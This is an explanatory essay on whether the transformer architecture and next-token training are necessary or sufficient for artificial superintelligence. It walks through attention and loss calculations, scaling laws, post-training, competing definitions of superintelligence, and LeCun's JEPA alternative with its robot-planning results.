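# Whether the transformer and next-token training are necessary or sufficient for artificial superintelligence

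## What is being asked, and how today's models are built

The strongest AI models of 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, most of them use an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is, roughly, AI that exceeds the best people across the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers disagree on whether scaling up this way of building models is sufficient for ASI, and on whether it is necessary or ASI could be built another way.

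Forecasts of superintelligence depend on whether the transformer and next-token training are necessary or sufficient for it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, considers four routes to superintelligence and finds that only scaling up present methods has a historical record to which a forecaster can fit a curve. It calls predictions that extend past a change of method "quite vacuous".

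Much safety work also depends on how AI systems are built. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind assumed that developers will keep building frontier systems as they do now, and considered two ways this could prove wrong. If progress stalls, both the plan and the danger matter less. If a new kind of system replaces today's, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate". For example, the plan sets aside the risk that a system's goals drift while it reasons, partly because current architectures sacrifice some capacity for step-by-step reasoning to train faster. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online publication Transformer, Adam Marblestone of the research organisation Convergent Research argued that models trained on human writing pick up something close to ordinary human values, which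 a system that learns only from its own trial and error would lack.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Williamson (2026) split "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, dividing "tickled" into "tick" and "led", and "echidna" into "ech", "id" and "na". In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented six models and released their data and code. The largest model has a list of 250,624 tokens.

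The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each input token. In the large K2 model, each vector has 6,144 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which applies attention and a feed-forward step.

Attention lets each position draw on the positions before it. By multiplying its vector with learned matrices, each position produces a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more weight to the values whose keys match better. If the queries and keys have d entries, the weight on position j is

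wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

and the output is the weighted average Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ.

In this example with invented numbers, the last of the three tokens "Anna lost her" has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Anna", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "lost" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "her". Multiplying the query with each key entry by entry and adding up the results gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is their weighted sum, (0.76, 0.33). Most of the output at "her" comes from "Anna", which is useful for guessing what she lost. The K2 model computes 48 such queries in parallel at each position in every layer. It also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text, because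 the formula would otherwise ignore the order of the earlier tokens.

The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix, with the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) at every position. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which hold many versions of the feed-forward step and choose a few for each token. In most of its layers, the K2 model chooses 8 of 192 versions and adds one that every token uses, so only about 23 billion of its 375 billion weights act on any one token. The network adds each operation's output to its input vector, so later layers can still use the earlier information.

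After the last layer, the 61st in this case, a final matrix turns each vector into a score for every token on the list, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Easy and hard questions go through the same number of layers, which limits what a single pass can compute. To write text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

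"Transformer" has become a rather loose word for today's models. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot reached 2.8 trillion weights with K3, a model in its Kimi line that uses a modified form of attention (Kimi, 2026). The K3 model card also lists a change to how layers pass on earlier results. Whether such a design still counts as a transformer is partly a matter of naming, so anyone who holds that transformers are necessary has to say how far the design may change.

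### The next-token loss

Developers begin with random weights, at which point the output is close to uniform noise. They then need a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ this number, the loss, is

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

that is, minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.001 as the first token of a text, then gives "lost" 0.02, "her" 0.25 and "keys" 0.1. With natural logarithms the four terms are 6.91, 3.91, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss for "Anna lost her keys" is 14.51. If the model had given "keys" a probability of 0.2, the last term would have been 1.61 and the loss 13.82.

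Developers train the model by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat this over many batches of text. Attention never uses later tokens, so one pass over a training text gives a prediction at every position. Writing a new text takes a separate pass for each token. Williamson showed samples from a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. It produced a jumble of letters after 200 steps, recognisable words and a speech by Coriolanus after 1,000, and a passable imitation after 2,400.

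The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody could know in advance that Anna lost her keys and not her temper. Its minimum is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. A large part of the dispute is over how much ability a model needs to get near that minimum. Williamson gave an example from Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, in which the missing token is the name of a point in the middle of a proof. A reader who has only the paragraph can tell that a point must come next but not which one, while someone who knows some geometry and has followed the previous page can be almost certain. Williamson concluded that a system which predicts very well must have some sort of understanding. The example shows that the objective can reward understanding, but not whether gradient descent finds it, or whether understanding at the level of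 the people who wrote the text is enough for superintelligence.

### The pipeline of 2026

The first stage, pretraining, applies this loss to an enormous collection of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The large K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Its developers then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. Pretraining data no longer consist only of human writing. The K2 team's data include about ten trillion synthetic tokens, which software generated.

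The result is a base model. Williamson compared it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, likely to produce insults, lies or gibberish about as often as they appear there. Developers then make the model useful through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers, usually with the same next-token loss. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass. When it comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

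Developers do not always follow that order. The K2 team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its large model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged their weights into one model and only then fine-tuned that model on examples that covered the remaining gaps.

How computation is divided between the training stages affects whether "next-token predictor" is still a fair description. Genewein and colleagues reported that over the past year, the later stages have begun to match and overtake general pretraining in computation. In *K2-Horizon*, pretraining still uses most of the computation. The two accounts need not conflict, since the first describes a trend across the field and the second describes a single university project. Outsiders cannot check the leading companies' figures, however, and Williamson called the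 details of their post-training closely guarded secrets.

Three further additions change how a model works in use. The first is the chain of thought, intermediate text that the model generates and then uses as input before it answers. Each extra token requires another full pass through the network, so a hard problem can receive more computation than an easy one even though the number of layers is fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers immediately gives a sugar cube, while a model with a chain of thought compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and answers with the coffee bean.

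Developers then give the model tools by wrapping it in software that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and act on the results in a loop. They call the combination an agent. Agents can also work in teams, with many copies of one model or several different models dividing a task and passing text to one another.

Developers added these pieces over about four years. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback, ChatGPT brought it to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI's o1 showed the value of training models to produce longer chains of thought in December 2024. By mid-2026, developers were testing their flagship models mainly on long agentic tasks.

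The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A model can use what is in its current input, and an agent can look up its own notes, but neither changes the weights. Developers change them between releases through further training.

### What counts as superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI, by their definition, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. It must do this in virtually all fields, which excludes narrow systems such as AlphaGo. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building a superintelligence themselves.

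The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used individual humans as the benchmark instead. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, noting that one cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

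Each definition covers systems that the other does not. One test case is a million fast copies of a model that is only as able as a good professional, organised well enough to outdo any research field. Genewein and colleagues thought it hard to deny that human-level systems at such a scale would amount to ASI. By Bostrom's wording, the group looks more like a company than a superintelligence, unless the copies are so tightly joined that they act as one mind. A single model that is much better than the best human in every field, but could not match ten years' work by a whole industry, would meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's.

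The choice of definition therefore changes what the recipe has to achieve. If teams count, training may only need to reach human level, provided that developers can run enough copies and the copies work well together. If only a single intellect counts, training has to carry one system past the best people, and the worry that human text holds it at their level becomes much more serious. Bostrom later counted teams. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a category made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system.

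### Necessary or sufficient, and for which recipe

A recipe is sufficient in principle if some amount of data and computation, however large, would produce ASI. It is sufficient in practice if the amounts people can gather in the time they have would be enough. A proof that a network could represent some skill is relevant to sufficiency in principle but may have no bearing on sufficiency in practice.

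Necessity divides in the same way, into a question of principle and a question of practice. Human brains are not transformers and do not train on trillions of tokens of text, so it is hard to argue that general intelligence requires either one in principle. In practice, the question is whether anyone will reach ASI by another method before current methods do. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan gives a practical reason to doubt it, which is that the money, chips and trained engineers are already committed to current methods.

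A recipe can also succeed directly, if the trained system is itself superintelligent, or indirectly, if that system falls short but invents the method that succeeds. The publication Transformer reported that some people in the field already take the indirect route seriously. Someone can therefore believe that language models will never be superintelligent and still expect them to lead to superintelligence within a few years.

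Much apparent disagreement comes from what people count as the current paradigm. Genewein and colleagues reported a fairly broad consensus that present methods are insufficient even for AGI. Yet they classed most of the missing pieces, such as lasting memory and learning after deployment, as evolutions of the current paradigm. They reserved "paradigm shift" for larger breaks, such as replacing text prediction with reinforcement learning from the start. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from the same company a year earlier, defined the current paradigm much more broadly as scale, learning and search, and included AlphaGo's mixture of reinforcement learning and search as an example. A system that learned everything by reinforcement could therefore be a paradigm shift under the first definition but part of the current paradigm under the second.

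People usually mean one of three things by this question. Each claim in the table can be about what is true in principle or in practice, and about the direct or the indirect route to superintelligence.

| Reading of the recipe | What it includes | If sufficient | If necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | A transformer trained only by next-token prediction on collected data | A base model can reach ASI | Every route to ASI runs through such a model, with nothing added |
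| The extended recipe | Pretraining plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, chain of thought, tools and teams of agents | A system of the 2026 kind, improved and enlarged, can reach ASI | ASI needs a transformer that first learned by next-token prediction |
| Any large network trained by gradient descent | Any architecture and any training objective, with or without human text | Some form of deep learning can reach ASI | Hand-written rules, or other ways of learning, cannot reach ASI without such a network |

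Both kinds of claim get weaker further down the table. If a base model can reach ASI, then so can the extended recipe and deep learning in general. If ASI needs a transformer with text pretraining, then it also needs a large trained network. The bottom row is the easiest to believe but the least useful to anyone planning for a particular kind of system. The same person can also take very different views of different rows. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not reach even human-level AI, but he has founded a company to build an alternative that is also a large neural network.

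## The case that scaling and extending today's recipe is enough

Defenders of today's methods rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises:

1. To predict text very well, a network has to model whatever produced the text, including the writers' reasoning and the world they describe.
2. As developers add weights, data and computation, the prediction loss falls along a curve that they can fit in advance.
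3. So far, models with a lower loss have been able to do a wider range of things.
4. Developers can close the remaining gaps by adding to the recipe, for instance with reinforcement learning or longer inputs, and do not have to replace it.

If all four premises continue to hold past human level, the extended recipe is sufficient for ASI. Someone who argues that pretraining alone is enough can drop the fourth premise, but then the other three must be sufficient to reach ASI.

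### Origins in 2019 and 2020

The fourth premise draws on a pattern in the history of AI. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that could use more computation had outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the subject. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models did better than systems built around phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, built-in knowledge helps for the length of a research project but later gets in the way.

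Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the methods that scale, and does not mention transformers or text prediction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported in *Richard Sutton* that Sutton considers large language models a dead end. The bitter lesson is a reason to expect some general, compute-intensive method to outperform the others, but we need a further argument to show that next-token training is that method.

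The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next token. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern took this as support for the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can just train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, that researchers would first have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a brain-like system and then enlarge it.

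The strong hypothesis does not depend on the transformer. Gwern thought that recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, would probably have worked too, though they would have cost more.

### What a good predictor has to know

Gwern illustrated the first premise with the stages of training, measured in bits per character (the loss with base-2 logarithms, averaged over characters). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A network that has learned how common each letter is gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. At about 2, its sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. Gwern attributes the gap between a fluent model and a person to everything the model still fails to understand, such as that ice cream does not melt in a freezer, or that a character who has died is still dead ten sentences later.

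Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument in an interview the day after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described text as "a projection of the world" and argued that a network can only compress it very well by learning some representation of the process behind it. Talking to Patel that month, he used this to challenge the view that a next-token predictor can only copy people. What people write comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor learns how these lead to behaviour. A user could then ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, the network might extrapolate the answer from the ordinary people in its data.

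Sutskever expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. He also thought AGI would quite likely not take the form of "this exact paradigm". The extrapolation is the weakest step, because the loss only measures predictions against text that real people wrote, none of which comes from the imaginary genius.

There is evidence that training can produce an internal model of the process that generated the data, at least in small cases. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and could then reconstruct the board position from the network's internals.

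Gwern had nevertheless found the first premise unconvincing on its own. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but many known algorithms would solve AI in theory and need a computer larger than the universe. A network might need more text than exists to learn to reason, or it might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. Whether the argument works at a feasible size depends on how fast the loss falls.

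### How the loss falls with scale

The best-known formula for this dates from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of the text, which is the minimum loss. The second term is the extra loss from limited network size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents a and b set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values are dated, since they describe one company's text and training methods in 2022, but they show how such a curve behaves.

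The main model in that study, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor. Ten times the computation therefore means multiplying each by √10, or about 3.16.

| Computation | Weights | Tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss |
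|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0564 | 0.1182 | 1.865 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, and the second, which is ten times as large in absolute terms, lowers it by only 0.051. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5% and then to 16.3%. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

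The argument still holds despite this because computation has grown so fast. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiplied 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and rounded down. At that rate, moving down one row of the table takes about a year if developers can find enough tokens.

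In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, Beren Millidge (2025) suggested that the curve is regular because of the data. On this account, a network first learns the patterns that explain most of the variation in its training data, then progressively smaller ones. Mathematicians can prove this for linear networks, and Millidge hypothesizes that ordinary networks learn in almost the same way. Models trained on random data follow a different curve. If Millidge is right, the exponents are partly a property of human text, and other training data could make progress faster or slower.

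### Why a lower loss does not tell us which abilities follow

The formula does not predict which abilities a model gains when its loss falls from 1.937 to 1.865. Gwern gave the example of a sentence that begins "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things". If one model always gets the pronoun right and another picks "he" or "she" at random, any reader would notice, but their losses would differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so the same small fall could come from slightly better guesses at common phrases or from a new ability to follow proofs, which helps with very few tokens.

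Using an earlier OpenAI formula, Gwern projected that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would have a loss of 1.24, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. In the essay, Gwern asked what such a model would learn, answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody else who did. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) turned this into a formal objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They accepted that researchers can test whether error falls as computation increases. But they argued that researchers can't falsify the further claim, that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls, unless its defenders say which abilities will emerge and when.

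The third premise therefore does not follow from the second. It is a fairly good generalisation from past models, but those models differed in more than their loss. For example, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-1 and GPT-2 and now runs Anthropic, recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it could continue the pattern with a rough linear regression. Amodei attributed the change to the breadth of the data, which a formula that only counts tokens leaves out.

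### What the defenders claim now

Amodei made this case to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he had written down in 2017. It holds that clever new techniques matter little compared with seven factors: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two that keep the calculations numerically stable. Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning both provide such an objective. He reported that on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, performance rises with the logarithm of training time, much as it did in pretraining. He expects training on a broader range of tasks to bring the same kind of generalisation that training on broader text brought to GPT-2.

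The 2017 hypothesis covers almost any large network, but Amodei's forecast for today's systems is about the extended recipe. He said that pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with what models can learn from their current input, "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center". If they weren't, he expected them to get much of the way there. He put the chance of success within ten years at 90%, and gave about even odds on one to three years. His main technical doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thought developers had a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two, but most of AI's effect on the world might not require it.

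Anthropic describes the geniuses as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners, so Amodei's 90% is a forecast of ASI if teams of copies count as ASI, but not necessarily if ASI must be a single intellect.

Other researchers associated with fast progress have made more limited claims. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligence in 2036. Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which models master everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment but never generalise beyond it, and learning after deployment remains unsolved. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking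 Machines, agreed with the scenario. He added that each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle could repeat more often than expected. Both were discussing models trained with reinforcement learning, and neither argued that pretraining alone would be enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence very soon, but he doesn't expect current methods to reach it directly. They only have to produce AI that is good at AI research. In a November debate (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he put the chance that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 at slightly more than half, and said he expects limitations such as inefficient use of data to "melt away" afterwards. His opponent, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that automation would set off such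 an acceleration within three years.

Sutskever no longer relies on scaling the way he did in 2023. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026.

### The trend since reasoning models

Researchers have to measure a model's abilities separately, since the loss does not show which ones it has. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI fitted one line to the best models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that were not trained to reason in long chains of thought, and another to the best reasoning models, which were. The first line rises 6 points a year, while the second, which starts with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024, rises 14.

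The second fit uses 13 models and ends in June 2026. Extended to mid-November, it gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. This is the top of the interval, so progress has at least kept up with the trend and may have sped up.

These figures support the fourth premise much more than the case for pretraining alone. GPT-4.5, the last model on the slower line, scored 138 in February 2025, when the reasoning model o1 had already reached 143. GPT-5 later scored 7 points higher than o1 with less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. The recipe's largest recent gain thus came from an added component, although every reasoning model still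 starts from a pretrained one. The comparison does not show how far pretraining could have gone, since developers moved their effort elsewhere.

### Could the curve level off?

The loss curve has to level off, because it cannot go below the entropy of the text. Whether scaling is enough depends on how much ability a model gains before then. In 2023 Patel thought that a model that reached this floor could automate most cognitive work, but that developers might never get close if they ran out of data. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

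Defenders answer that people have predicted a plateau many times, yet the loss has continued to fall as expected. Patel noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its computation. His fictional believer also asked why there should be a hard limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning when networks had already acquired common sense. A stronger answer is that abilities can keep growing even if one curve flattens, as they did in 2024 when reasoning models became the main source of gains.

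That answer has limits. Genewein and colleagues found scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but noted cases where simple ones break down. No scaling law predicts that a new component will appear when an old one slows, and the index shows only one such case. The trend was also linear over time while effective compute grew exponentially. If capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, progress will slow once companies can no longer multiply their spending by 2.5 every year, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

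The fourth premise could also become true by definition. If every method that works counts as an extension of the recipe, no result could show that the recipe was insufficient. Amodei's version partly avoids this because he named pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning from the current input as the components that may be enough.

### Do the benchmarks measure general ability?

A model can do well on tests without being generally able. In Patel's 2023 dialogue, the sceptic complained that a popular benchmark mostly tested facts that a web search would turn up. On a test of real changes to software projects, GPT-4 succeeded only 1.7% of the time. The problem remains with much stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard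 Epoch expects of its employees.

Defenders can reply that the gaps keep closing. Amodei gave the example of computer use, where scores on one benchmark rose from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year. Models have also solved open problems in mathematics, whose answers were not in any benchmark. This is good evidence that models do more than repeat memorised facts, but weaker evidence of general ability, because mathematics and software are the areas where automatic checks make training easiest.

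Hong's result is compatible with either view. A model can improve every year and still fall short of a competent employee, and a single round of tests does not show how fast the gap is shrinking. Repeating the same tasks with later models would show whether performance on real work improves along with the index. But no score on the index marks human level or ASI, so extrapolating the trend does not tell us when superintelligence will arrive.

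## The case that models must learn from the world, not from text

Sutskever and Gwern argued that a network has to learn about the world to predict text well. Two groups of critics think text is a poor source for learning about the world. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, wants models that learn by observing the world and predicting it in abstract terms. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions. LeCun's plans also include agents that act, but either position could be right without the other. LeCun's main complaint is about what a model predicts, while Sutton's is that a language model learns without acting.

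### Why LeCun objects to predicting every detail

According to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026), LeCun grants that language models are good at text and code but sees limits to their use in systems that must work reliably in the real world. He argued in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

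LeCun thinks the obvious remedy, training on video to predict pixels the way a language model predicts tokens, would waste most of the effort. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that LeCun co-wrote, gives the example of a field, where a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact location of each blade of grass. If the loss counts every pixel, the grass may contribute more to it than the object does, and the network uses capacity on details that aren't needed for planning.

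This argument is weaker against models trained on text. A language model does not have to choose between "keys" and "temper" after "Anna lost her", because it can give each possible next token a probability, whereas no model can list every possible next frame of a video. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, about 87% of Chinchilla's loss came from entropy, the inherent unpredictability of the text, but that figure does not measure how much of the network is devoted to the unpredictable parts. LeCun's better argument against language models is that text leaves out most of what a child sees.

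### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An embedding, or representation, is the set of vectors into which a network turns an input. On video, training goes like this:

1. The software takes a clip y and hides parts of it, which leaves the incomplete clip x.
2. One encoder turns x into vectors.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip y into vectors, which serve as the targets.
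4. A predictor receives the vectors for x and the positions of the hidden parts, and predicts the target vectors at those positions.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

In V-JEPA 2, the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and target vectors. If the target for a hidden patch is (2, 0, 1) and the predictor gives (1.5, 0.5, 1), the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. This calculation doesn't use pixels, so if the second encoder leaves the grass out of its vectors, the predictor doesn't have to predict it.

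But the encoders could also leave out everything else. If both give (0, 0, 0) for every clip, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the vectors are useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, explains this failure, which researchers call representation collapse. A language model can't reach zero loss this way because its targets are the actual tokens.

To prevent collapse, Assran and colleagues made the second encoder's weights a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, instead of adjusting them by gradient descent. Training therefore can't directly move the targets to meet the predictions. Constant vectors would still give a loss of zero, so this makes collapse less likely without ruling it out. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists other solutions, such as starting from an already trained encoder or adding a term to the loss that penalises vectors carrying too little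 information.

So far the model only fills in gaps, so to plan it needs a predictor that also takes an action as input. The software encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, runs many possible actions through the predictor, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot carries out that action, takes a new image and plans again.

### What V-JEPA 2 achieved with a robot

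Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on a million images and more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot video. The clips included the position of the arm and gripper, but not a description of the task or whether it succeeded. The predictor used the current frame, the arm's position and its next movement to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.

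They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies recorded demonstrations, and in the second laboratory also with Cosmos, which plans by generating video.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
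| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 chose an action in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video. The comparison is fairly good evidence for predicting representations when a robot has to plan. But the systems also differ in size and training data, and the results of ten trials could owe a lot to luck. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites later work that credits the combination of action inputs and prediction in representation space. None of this work compares learning from video with learning from text.

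The researchers also helped the robot by giving it pictures of two intermediate stages, as well as the goal, for the pick-and-place tasks. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. The system is still a long way from planning a research project, because its predictions get less accurate with each step it plans ahead and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

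AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA target but found current models brittle. Newer designs try to fix these weaknesses. *LeWorldModel* (2026), also co-authored by LeCun, trains a JEPA end to end from pixels, and *CF-JEPA* adds structure to that model to make it more robust. *H-JEPA* (2026) introduces a hierarchy of world models for planning. AMI Labs' own progress is unclear. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article, describes the company as very secretive about it.

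### Do small errors add up?

In talks in 2023, LeCun made another argument, this time against any model that writes one token after another. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of a fatal error, one from which the answer never recovers. The chance that a text of n tokens contains no such error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, so a model that is right 99% of the time would almost never finish a long answer correctly.

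The result depends heavily on which errors count as fatal. Suppose the model notices and repairs 99 out of 100 errors. The effective e is then 0.0001, and the chance of success at 1,000 tokens rises to about 0.90. But at the same repair rate, the chance falls to about 0.00005 at 100,000 tokens, almost as low as it was at 1,000 tokens without repair. To succeed half of the time at 100,000 tokens, a model would need an effective error rate of about seven in a million.

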